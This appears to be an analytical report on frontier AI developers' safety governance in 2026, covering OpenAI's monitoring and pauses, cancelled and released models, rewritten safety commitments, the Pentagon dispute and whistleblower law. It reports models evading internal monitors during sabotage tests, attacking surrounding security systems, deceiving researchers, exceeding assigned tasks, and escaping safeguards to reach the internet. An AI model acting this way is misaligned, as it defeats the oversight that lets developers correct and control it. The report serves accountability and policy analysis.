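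A new control at OpenAI gave staff some authority to pause work without waiting for the chief executive. Automated monitors now page safety, security and research staff when a model seems to have crossed a critical security boundary. If the staff can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This is the clearest rule for stopping work in any of OpenAI's August posts.

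#### The decision to release Astra

OpenAI released Astra 27 days after announcing that it might be Critical. A limited group of organisations got the model first, and paying customers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI restricted its most advanced cyber capabilities to a smaller group of testers.

OpenAI had substantial evidence for releasing Astra. In one test, it gave models extremely hard hacking tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. Without its usual safeguards, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. But OpenAI also found that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when researchers told it to carry out sabotage. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that the absence of failures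 in its tests did not establish that the model was reliable elsewhere.

The framework gave management no formula for weighing these findings. A cautious executive could have treated the monitoring result as grounds for further delay, which would have been equally consistent with the written rules.

### OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, an improved model, in October. At the end of September, news organisations reported that it had cancelled the release. The New York Times attributed the decision to the model's failure to meet safety standards, as reported in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026). The Wall Street Journal similarly reported that, during internal tests, the model had not followed instructions, had tried to deceive researchers and had acted beyond its assigned tasks, as summarised in *OpenAI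 cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026).

An AFP report in The Straits Times, *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026), said more mildly that OpenAI had considered the model unreliable and found that it often ignored instructions. On 29 September the company launched GPT-6.1 Sol, an update to a different model, at one-fifth of Astra's price.

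AFP did not name a person or committee responsible for cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's written procedure may have played a part, because the company had introduced alignment tests that could block internal use of Astra models. The model may have failed one of those tests and been blocked under the rules, or it may have passed and executives who still had doubts used their discretion to cancel it. Developers normally don't publish a system card for a cancelled model, so outsiders have less evidence about it than about a released one.

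### Safety rules or convenience?

A developer may hold a model back because its managers believe the model is too dangerous, or because it is unfinished, expensive to run or bad for the company's reputation. Managers can have both kinds of reason at once, and a company will usually prefer to talk about safety.

Convenience alone can explain some delays, such as Google's postponement of a flagship model that was behind in coding. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to classify, because a model that ignores instructions and deceives its users is both dangerous and a poor product. OpenAI had designed Astra to work with less human help, and few businesses would pay for an assistant they could not trust to work unsupervised. OpenAI also had a cheaper model ready for its annual developer conference. The cancellation is therefore weak evidence of what OpenAI would do with a dangerous model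 that customers liked.

The August pause is better evidence of concern for safety because it slowed OpenAI's research while the company was behind its main competitor. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" to its research, and estimated that the new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset* (2026) put Anthropic's annualised revenue at over $65 billion and OpenAI's at about $40 billion, and quoted Altman as saying that getting safety right mattered more than "any company's momentum".

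But the pause was limited. Work on customer products continued, and the largest run was training again ten days after OpenAI disclosed the hold. The company had also just suffered a public security failure, so it had commercial reasons to show that it could control its models. The breach probably did more to cause the pause than the framework, since OpenAI stopped some work before concluding that Astra might be Critical.

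The safety explanation for limiting access to Claude Mythos Preview is credible because Anthropic gave up sales that its own policy allowed. But serving a very large model takes a lot of computing power, and serving only a few partners takes less of it while still bringing in valuable customers.

Several facts would help to separate the explanations:

- what the testers and the Safety Advisory Group recommended, and whether they did so before executives changed the launch plans
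- how GPT-6.1 Astra performed on the tasks that customers pay for
- whether OpenAI wrote down the conditions for restarting its largest run before it saw the results of the smaller ones
- whether the computing power for that run sat idle during the hold or went to products that earned money
- whether Anthropic widened access to its restricted model when safeguards improved or when it had more computing power
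- how often management has rejected a recommendation to wait.

The most informative disclosure would be a record of management accepting unwelcome advice about a commercially attractive model, because it would be hard to argue that management did so only out of convenience. OpenAI could publish such a record without revealing technical secrets. Until it does, the California attorney general's office is among the few outsiders that can ask about this, at its quarterly meetings with senior staff.

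## Have the developers kept to their missions and written commitments?

The developers have kept some narrow promises and broken a few, but they have often rewritten the promises that could have hurt them most. OpenAI apparently never gave its alignment team the computing power it had promised. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its general promise to pause when safeguards were not ready. That same week, it refused to give up two limits on military use, although the Pentagon threatened to punish it. Most mission statements are too vague for anyone to show that a company has broken them.

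### Which commitments can an outsider check?

An outsider can check a commitment only if it specifies an act, a threshold that triggers the act, and a date. A promise to take safety seriously includes none of these. If a company promises to retest its models every three months, anyone with the records can see whether it did. A flat ban on a particular use is simpler still, because it applies to every case from the day the company adopts it.

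Even a precise promise can disappear without anyone breaking it. Most of these commitments are voluntary, so a developer can rewrite one before the threshold arrives. The main cases come out as follows:

| Developer | Commitment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Stronger safeguards for models that might help make biological weapons | Kept in 2025, after narrowing the security standard |
| Anthropic | A report on sabotage risk for each model clearly beyond Claude Opus 4.5 | Kept for Claude Opus 4.6 |
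| Anthropic | No use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or autonomous weapons | Kept under pressure from the Pentagon |
| Anthropic | Tests for dangerous capabilities every three months | Broken once, by three days |
| OpenAI | 20% of its computing power for superintelligence alignment | Apparently broken |
| xAI | A finished safety framework within three months | Broken, by about three months |
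| Anthropic | A pause if safeguards are not ready | Rewritten before it took effect |
| Google | No AI for weapons or abusive surveillance | Kept at a cost in 2018, withdrawn in 2025 |
| OpenAI | Its successive mission statements | Too vague to judge |
| Anthropic | Not speeding up the frontier | Too vague to judge |
| OpenAI | Limits on how far AI may surpass people | Too vague to judge |

Anthropic appears so often in this table because it has written more specific promises than its competitors. A count of broken promises would make the companies that promised least look better than they should, because they have fewer promises to break.

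### OpenAI's mission statement

American nonprofits describe their mission in an annual tax return, and the tax authority can use the description to judge whether an organisation still deserves its exemption. The programmer Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, compared OpenAI's returns for 2016 to 2024 and found these main changes:

- **2016:** OpenAI aimed to benefit humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It wanted to help the world build safe AI and to share its plans openly.
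- **2018:** It removed the sentence about sharing its plans.
- **2021:** It no longer aimed to help the world build safe AI, and planned to develop and deploy safe AI itself.
- **2022:** It added the word "safely", so that its mission was to build AI that "safely benefits humanity".
- **2024:** It replaced the whole text with one sentence about ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. The references to safety and to financial return disappeared.

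News coverage focused on the removal of "safely" from OpenAI's mission statement. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, writes that the word had appeared in every earlier filing, but the texts the article reproduces include it only in 2022 and 2023. The earlier versions referred to "safe" AI instead. The article also reproduces only six versions, which means five changes rather than the six in its title. The 2024 return was still the first with no mention of safety.

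In a reply quoted by Gioino, OpenAI said the "words and approach changed to serve the same goal". Its website still describes safety as part of what the mission requires. The reply is partly convincing, because OpenAI's 2018 charter, a separate statement of principles, already defined the mission in almost the same words as the 2024 return. OpenAI reused this older wording rather than inventing a weaker version for its investors.

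Ebrahim argues that the boards will be hard to hold accountable for safety when neither the Foundation's mission nor the company's mentions it, and he concludes that the board has apparently abandoned its mission of safety. The wording alone can't support that conclusion. No version of the mission named a specific act or threshold, so a board could have released a dangerous model under the old text and argued that it was still pursuing the mission. The 2025 agreement with California gives the state more to enforce, because it requires safety decisions to be based only on the mission.

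The missing phrase about financial return is more informative because it described a real restraint. OpenAI deleted it in a tax return filed in late 2025, around the time it removed the caps on investors' profits.

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI also promised to stop competing with another project and help it instead if that project shared OpenAI's values, cared about safety and came close to building AGI first. The charter suggested a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a rough trigger. But OpenAI would decide which rivals shared its values and how close they were, so no outsider could show that the conditions had been met.

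### The 20% computing pledge and the closed safety teams

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to work out within four years how to control AI much more intelligent than people. Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike led it. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. This was one of the most concrete safety promises any developer had made, because computing power is expensive and teams inside a company compete for it.

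OpenAI closed the team in May 2024, after both leaders had resigned, and said it would integrate the team's work into its other research. Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed people, that the team had never received anything near 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly refused its requests for more. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem* (Goldman, 2026) quotes a post in which he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Leike had left for a competitor, but he knew what the team received because he had led it.

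In August 2024 Altman described the pledge differently, writing that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the whole company. That covers far more than research on superintelligence. For example, it could include work on filters that stop ChatGPT from giving harmful answers, even though OpenAI would need those filters to sell the product anyway.

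OpenAI's one defence is that the original pledge covered a fixed amount of computing power, to be spent over the four years to July 2027. Its capacity has grown so much since 2023 that it may already have spent that amount on alignment through other teams. There is good evidence that OpenAI failed the Superalignment team, but it has never published figures that would show whether it has spent the promised total.

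OpenAI created the Mission Alignment team in 2024 to keep AGI development true to the company's founding purpose. It dissolved the seven-person team in February 2026, according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another*. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became OpenAI's chief futurist and said the team's research was "wrapping up".

Closing a safety team breaks a promise only if the company had promised to keep the team, and the same people may do the same work elsewhere. Spreading safety staff among product teams could give them more influence over what the company builds. But a separate team has a leader, a budget and a stated task, which makes it easier to see when the company neglects that task. OpenAI closed two such teams in less than two years, not counting the disputed case of the Preparedness team.

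### Did Anthropic promise not to push the frontier?

In a 2023 essay on its approach to safety, Anthropic wrote that it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. It had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and held it back, partly for this reason. It released Claude once the gap between its model and the best public ones had narrowed.

In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 and announced that the largest version beat OpenAI's GPT-4 on many standard tests. Some people who had talked to Anthropic's leaders in earlier years complained that they had understood the company to have promised never to advance the frontier of AI capabilities. No such written promise is public, and the 2023 essay expressed a wish and described a past decision, so nobody can show that Anthropic broke a commitment.

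Anthropic's position has nevertheless changed a great deal. Mowshowitz reads the October 2026 prospectus as making recursive self-improvement the core of the business plan, with a warning that the company will lose to its rivals without it. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a leading company can pull its competitors towards safer practices, which he calls a "race to the top", but admits that being ahead also accelerates the field.

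In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) answers that Anthropic draws its competitors into two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence. He believes that even the best practices are inadequate, which would make this a bad trade. Amodei's defence depends on the belief that careful engineering can make the risks very small.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

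Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would need. According to GovAI's summary, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Pausing remained the default in the 2024 version, but Anthropic could lower its requirements if a competitor was about to cross the same threshold without comparable safeguards.

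The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 changed the rule itself. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". An appendix describes when it will still delay a highly capable model, meaning roughly one that could double the pace of AI progress:

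| Situation | Earlier versions | Since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead | Pause until safeguards are ready | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| All close competitors have strong safeguards | Pause until safeguards are ready | Delay until its own are at least as good |
| The race is close and some competitors are careless | Pause until safeguards are ready, with a possible exception | No promise to delay |

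The last row describes the situation in which keeping a promise to pause would hurt Anthropic most, and the company said it was preparing for that situation. The two remaining promises depend on "clear" or "strong" evidence about what competitors are doing, which Anthropic admits it will often lack. Management can therefore conclude in good faith that neither promise applies.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. The first was that its tests could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and stronger models had arrived before such trials finished. The second reason was that governments had moved slowly, and the third was that no company could meet the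 highest requirements alone. The research organisation RAND had described the security needed against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible".

Executives spoke more openly about competition. One told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Firstpost quotes a company statement that cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

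Anthropic acknowledged that it was restructuring the policy before its models reached the higher levels, and that the situation it feared, in which it paused while careless rivals continued, had not yet arisen. Strictly speaking, Anthropic didn't break its promise, but it withdrew the promise before anyone could see whether it would keep it.

Anthropic had done something similar on a smaller scale in May 2025. Its ASL-3 security standard, meant to protect models from theft, had covered all insiders except highly sophisticated ones working for a state. On 14 May, Anthropic amended a footnote so that the standard no longer covered any sophisticated insiders or any insiders compromised by a state. It activated the standard for the first time later that month. The company called the revision minor, but narrowing a rule just before having to comply with it is a poor sign, even if the narrower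 rule was more realistic.

However, the policy did change what Anthropic built. The company says the ASL-3 requirement pushed it to develop better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. It also reported that a 2024 review found it had finished one round of tests three days late and had omitted some basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. Its next policy lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six because, it said, the shorter interval led to rushed work.

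OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also made some of their safety commitments depend on what competitors do. Since 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI announces the change and does not meaningfully raise the overall risk. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework states that Google may follow some of the framework's measures only if others adopt them too.

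### Would any of them slow down alone?

Anthropic's stated position on slowing down has moved since the February revision. In September 2026 Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that the industry had to slow the growth of AI capabilities. Two things had persuaded him: AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face in July. He proposed that

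1. outside evaluators work inside each developer with access like an employee's,
2. developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government support, and
3. democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the evaluators and made the rest conditional on coordination. Mowshowitz reads its prospectus from the following month as repeating this.

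On 30 November, however, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. (Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text.) He said no incident had prompted the delay, and that it would give Anthropic time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the files that contain a trained model. Anthropic has also moved more than 100 technical staff from teams that advance the frontier to alignment and other projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

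The announcement also included an experimental rule that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models (Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Embedded evaluators could check compliance because the rule specifies both the restricted use and the length of the wait. The rule is much weaker than the one Amodei wants from legislators, which would require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model is used to help build the next.

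News reports differ on what else Anthropic has stopped. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models, whereas Rojas writes that the delay affects an unreleased generation but not current products. A delay in training is a stronger restraint than a delay in release, because it also delays internal use.

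Anthropic will therefore slow down for a short time even if other developers do not, but it has not promised to stop unless they do too. Amodei calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build the technology first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible, but he does not specify what evidence would lead it to stop.

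It is also unclear how much the delay has cost Anthropic so far. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose on the news, perhaps because investors thought a six-week delay was worth accepting to reduce the risk of an accident. Anthropic announced the delay while facing growing criticism from AI safety advocates who had once been close allies. It may have had several motives, but the delay goes further than either the February policy or the prospectus required.

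OpenAI has also slowed work on its own, though after failures. Besides pausing in August, it delayed training its most powerful models in September after an internal model evaded security safeguards and gained access to the internet, Lotz reports. On the day of Amodei's second essay, Altman and Greg Brockman argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that they wrote they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control.

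*People must remain in control of the future* proposes limits that would loosen as safety techniques and human abilities improved. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each new threshold. In a commentary on the proposal, Downes (2026) calls this a fancy way of setting no limits. That is a little harsh for an opening proposal, because a shared standard could supply the missing numbers. Until one does, the proposal contains no specific limit that OpenAI could violate.

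Leaders at other companies have also welcomed a slower pace in general terms. Musk and Altman responded favourably to Amodei's September essay, and Semafor reported in February that the head of Google DeepMind doubted that one company could slow down without regulators. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objects to letting the industry police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down. The company in the lead can benefit from a slower race, which is a good reason to want someone else to set the limits, though it doesn't show that the limits would be wrong.

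### Google, Meta and xAI

Google published its AI principles in June 2018, after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage. The principles listed applications Google would not pursue, including weapons and any surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. That October, Google withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it could not be sure the work would fit its principles and that it lacked some of the required certifications.

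In February 2025 Google removed its list of AI applications it would not pursue, which had included weapons. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, said that global competition for AI leadership had intensified, that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments should work together to support national security. The new principles promise human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Outsiders could have checked whether Google was building a weapon much more easily than they can check whether its oversight is appropriate.

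Meta's best-known promise was to release models that anyone could download and modify, which Zuckerberg described in July 2024 as a long-term commitment. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released this way. The original commitment did not specify which models it covered, so Meta could narrow it without clearly breaking it.

xAI did set itself a date. In February 2025 it published a draft safety framework and promised a revised version within three months. The deadline passed in May, and xAI published the finished framework in August. Missing a deadline by three months did no known harm, but the company had chosen the date itself and needed no competitor's cooperation to meet it.

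### The Pentagon dispute

A developer's conduct is most informative when keeping a commitment is expensive. Anthropic had sold its models to the American military and did not object to most military uses. It wanted assurances on two points, that the government would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons. The Pentagon refused to accept any restrictions. The dispute then developed as follows:

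- **Late February 2026:** Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he was declaring Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label that can shut a company out of defence work. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon.
- **August:** A federal court in California found that one such designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech.
- **25 September:** A federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation, made under a different law, by two votes to one.
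- **13 October:** Anthropic asked the full appeals court to hear the case again.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court for a rehearing (The Next Web, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026) explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* that the appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. That ruling still stood in mid-November. The two courts had to decide what the government could do to Anthropic, not whether the company's limits were wise.

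Anthropic kept its two limits when it could have signed the government's terms. OpenAI had removed its explicit bans on military and warfare uses in 2024, as Goldman notes, so it had less in writing to give up when it too negotiated with the Pentagon over safety constraints. Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg suggest in Bloomberg Government that the companies' structures help explain the difference. OpenAI can present a defence contract as income for its Foundation's charitable work, whereas Anthropic has no charitable parent to fund and has to defend each contract as part of its mission.

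Their explanation is plausible but hard to test with two companies. Amodei and his colleagues might have refused under any legal form, and there is no public sign that the Long-Term Benefit Trust influenced the decision.

One refusal is also weak evidence of a general habit. Google gave up a chance at a much larger contract in 2018, then dropped the ban behind that decision less than seven years later. Only days before Hegseth's declaration, Anthropic announced that it was ending its general promise to pause. Mowshowitz judges that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company in the short term, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has little choice.

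The limits were narrow. Goldman cites a Washington Post report that the military used a targeting system containing Claude to identify and prioritise targets in Iran during the dispute. It is also uncertain how much the refusal cost Anthropic. Goldman reported in early March that the company's annualised revenue had recently passed $19 billion, up 36% in two weeks. Most of that growth probably had nothing to do with the Pentagon, but it meant that Anthropic could afford to lose the government's business. The dispute is good evidence that Anthropic will defend a clear, specific ban against a powerful customer, but we can infer much less from it about whether the company would hold back a model while a competitor overtook it.

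### Is it responsible to revise a promise?

One argument for revising the commitments is that the developers made them before anyone knew much about how AI would develop. In 2023 language models mostly answered questions in a chat window, but by 2026 they were writing code, using computers and working for long periods without help. A company that strictly followed its 2023 rules might focus on the wrong dangers or run tests that no longer measured anything useful. Anthropic had always described its policy as a living document, and it published the new text and its reasons for the changes.

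Its argument about competition also deserves a serious answer. If the most careful developer pauses and the others continue, the least careful ones set the pace of development, and the one that paused loses the money and models it needs for safety research. A promise is bad if keeping it would make the world more dangerous, and admitting this early is more honest than quietly ignoring the promise later.

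On the other hand, a promise is meant to hold even when keeping it becomes inconvenient, since a developer doesn't need a written policy to do what it would have done anyway. Competition was also not new in 2026, as Anthropic already had rivals when it made the promise. According to Semafor, a member of Anthropic's board defended the new policy as an alternative to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The phrase refers to Odysseus, who has his crew tie him to the mast because he knows he will want to steer towards the Sirens once he hears them, and the ropes would be useless if he could untie them himself.

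Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider any developer's safety promises worthless. He also asks why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic can't. This distrust matters beyond Anthropic because Amodei's plan for a slower pace requires competitors to believe one another's promises.

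The two sides are partly arguing about different changes. Better knowledge of what tests can measure is a good reason to replace a threshold, but not to make the duty to pause depend on competitors. That change rests on the argument about competition, which would justify weakening almost any burdensome promise for as long as the race continues. Every developer can also make that argument about its rivals. Anthropic's later revisions have not all weakened its commitments; in April 2026, for example, it gave its trust new powers over outside reviews of its Risk Reports. Those powers improve scrutiny of a decision to proceed, but they don't restore the duty to pause.

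Developers could make their promises more reliable, and still be free to correct mistakes, by announcing any weaker rule several months before it takes effect. Anthropic can currently publish a new version of its policy on the day it takes effect. A delay would give employees, trustees and governments time to object, and would prevent management from removing a safeguard as soon as it became expensive.

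## What may employees say, and what protects them when they say it?

Employees of American frontier AI developers have legal protection when they report suspected lawbreaking to the government, and some in California and New York are also protected when they report serious dangers that involve no lawbreaking. Employees have very little protection if they give confidential information to a journalist or publish it themselves. Contracts have become less restrictive since 2024, when OpenAI stopped pressing departing employees to promise never to criticise it.

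### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI paid its staff partly in equity units that entitled them to a share of future profits. The units vested gradually, and employees were supposed to keep those that had vested. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a general release in which they gave up legal claims against the company, promised never to criticise it, and agreed not to reveal that the agreement existed. According to the summary of the report in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI insiders warn of 'human extinction' risk from AI systems*, anyone who refused could lose all their vested equity.

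OpenAI's documents allowed it to cancel a former employee's units and to bar the person from the organised sales in which staff turned units into cash. Being barred could be almost as costly as losing the units, because OpenAI was private and its equity had no open market. In two cases that Vox examined, departing employees had only seven days to sign. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused and put nearly $2 million at risk, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*.

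Altman wrote on 18 May that he had not known about the threat to vested equity, that it embarrassed him, and that OpenAI had never carried it out. Vox then published company documents signed by executives. In April 2023 Altman had signed the incorporation papers of the entity that held employees' equity, and those papers contained the powers to take the equity back. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had signed a letter telling a departing employee to sign the release within 60 days to keep their units.

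Altman's explanation is possible, because an executive can approve and sign a document without reading every clause. It is harder to believe that nobody senior knew, because the letter Kwon signed stated the condition plainly.

According to AIWI, a nonprofit that supports AI whistleblowers, OpenAI removed non-disparagement clauses from future contracts and released former employees from existing ones, unless the clause was mutual. The company also told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units. Its confidentiality agreements still forbid current and former employees to reveal trade secrets.

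In July 2024 whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets, about OpenAI's employment, severance and confidentiality agreements. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers* reports their claim that the agreements could have penalised staff for raising concerns with federal regulators and made them waive their right to whistleblower rewards. If so, the terms were probably illegal, because SEC rules forbid companies to obstruct people who want to report to the agency. The SEC has not announced any action. Two members of Congress, Warren and Trahan, also asked Altman about the company's whistleblower protections to judge whether federal intervention was necessary.

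### Exit terms at other developers

Anthropic had used non-disparagement terms too. AIWI reports that Anthropic removed them from its standard agreements and said it would not enforce existing ones against employees who raised safety concerns. Anthropic went a little further in its October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy, promising that any future non-disparagement clause would leave people free to raise safety concerns in public and to disclose that the clause existed.

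Meta has enforced a non-disparagement clause against a former employee. In 2025 Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director, published a memoir about the company. Meta invoked the severance agreement she had signed when she left in 2017, and an emergency arbitrator ordered her to stop promoting the book. The memoir was not mainly about AI, but the case shows that these clauses can restrict people many years after they leave.

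Little is publicly known about exit terms at Google DeepMind, xAI and the Chinese developers. OpenAI's terms became public because former employees leaked them, so the lack of similar leaks elsewhere is only weak evidence that other companies' terms are milder.

### Why ordinary whistleblower law fits badly

The United States has no single whistleblower law. Federal statutes protect private-sector workers who report particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as fraud on investors, and most states protect only people who report a violation of law. Many of the dangers that worry AI researchers involve no such violation. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, gives the example of a company that releases a model without following its own safety policy, which could be dangerous without being illegal.

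Suppose an OpenAI employee had noticed that the company's models could escape from their test environment, and had warned a government agency before OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face in July 2026. Sayidali and colleagues argue that it is unclear whether the law would have protected that employee. A weak test environment is not obviously a crime, and the models would not yet have broken into anything when the employee reported it.

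The law focuses on illegality because a court can decide whether someone reasonably suspected a crime, but would struggle to decide whether a model was too dangerous when experts disagree. If the law also protected reports of danger, any employee who lost an internal argument might claim to be a whistleblower. But the difficulty is manageable, since Congress has for decades protected federal employees who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, and New York applies the same test to private companies.

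### The "Right to Warn" letter

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which appears in full in VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety, call for right to warn*. Kokotajlo was one of the signatories. They argued that AI companies knew far more than outsiders about the risks of their systems, and that confidentiality agreements stopped the people best placed to speak. They asked the companies to:

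1. Stop making or enforcing agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and stop using vested equity to punish it.
2. Set up a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert organisation.
3. Allow staff to raise these concerns publicly, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. Not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

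OpenAI replied that it agreed rigorous debate was important and that it had already created an anonymous hotline. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found the signatories' charges thin, but noted that their agreements with the company might explain why. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the signatories had little to report or were not free to report it, because people who must keep details confidential will sound vague whether or not those details are alarming.

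The fourth request is the most contentious. An account of how a model defeats its safeguards could help an attacker do the same, and details of training methods could help a competitor or a foreign government. An employee may also be wrong about which facts are harmless. When OpenAI (2026) published its current policy on raising concerns, it cited national security as the reason it still prohibits disclosing trade secrets, except where the law protects the disclosure.

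The signatories partly accepted this objection, agreeing that staff should use a confidential process first if an adequate one existed. The two sides therefore disagree mostly about what should happen when a regulator or board does not act on a warning. Banning publication leaves the employee with no further recourse, but allowing it lets one person decide that a secret is worth revealing.

Confidential reports to government avoid most of the security problem. A 2016 federal law protects people from trade-secret claims when they disclose a secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. The law does not help an employee who is concerned about conduct that is dangerous but legal.

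### What the law covers

| Law | Who is covered | What they may report | To whom | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's general labour law | All employees | Suspected violations of law | Public bodies, superiors, and colleagues who can investigate or correct the problem | Damages, court orders, a penalty of up to $10,000 |
| California's SB 53 | Employees who handle the risk of critical safety incidents | Catastrophic risks, even if legal, and violations of the AI law | The state attorney general, federal authorities, superiors, and certain colleagues | As above, plus legal fees |
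| New York Labor Law, section 740 | Employees, former employees and individual contractors | Suspected violations of law, and substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety | A supervisor, then public bodies | Reinstatement, lost pay, punitive damages in some cases, a penalty of up to $10,000 |
| EU whistleblower directive and AI Act | Employees, former employees, contractors, job applicants, shareholders and others | Breaches of certain EU laws, including the AI Act | The company, public authorities, and the public in limited cases | National remedies, with the employer having to disprove retaliation |

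#### California

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. "Large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also publish and follow a safety framework, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a model, and avoid materially misleading statements about either.

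These duties widen what employees can report. Any employee, not just a safety specialist, can use California's general labour law to report a violation of SB 53. A large developer that ignores its own safety framework now breaks the law, so California's whistleblower protection now covers the example in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. But the protection depends on how much the company promises. Anthropic's framework did not require it to restrict Claude Mythos Preview, for instance, so an employee who objected to a wider release could not have reported it as a breach.

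SB 53 also lets some employees report a legal activity if they have reasonable cause to believe that it poses a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. The law defines that risk narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also help create a weapon of mass destruction, act without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or serious crime, or evade its developer's or user's control. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that this definition excludes an attack that a model carries out on a person's instructions, however large, and many smaller harms that add up over time.

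Only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents" get this extra protection. LawAI thinks the phrase could cover everyone who works on information security or only a few members of a safety team, and that a court may have to decide. An engineer who discovers a danger by accident cannot know in advance which reading will apply.

The bill excludes contractors. An earlier draft covered them, according to a California State Assembly analysis. This is a serious gap because developers often hire contractors to attack their models in search of weaknesses.

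The rules of proof favour employees. Someone who sues needs to show only that their report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report. The court can also order the company to stop the retaliation while the case continues. The state can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliation, compared with up to $1 million for breaking SB 53's publication rules. A private lawsuit is therefore a much stronger deterrent than the fine.

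#### New York

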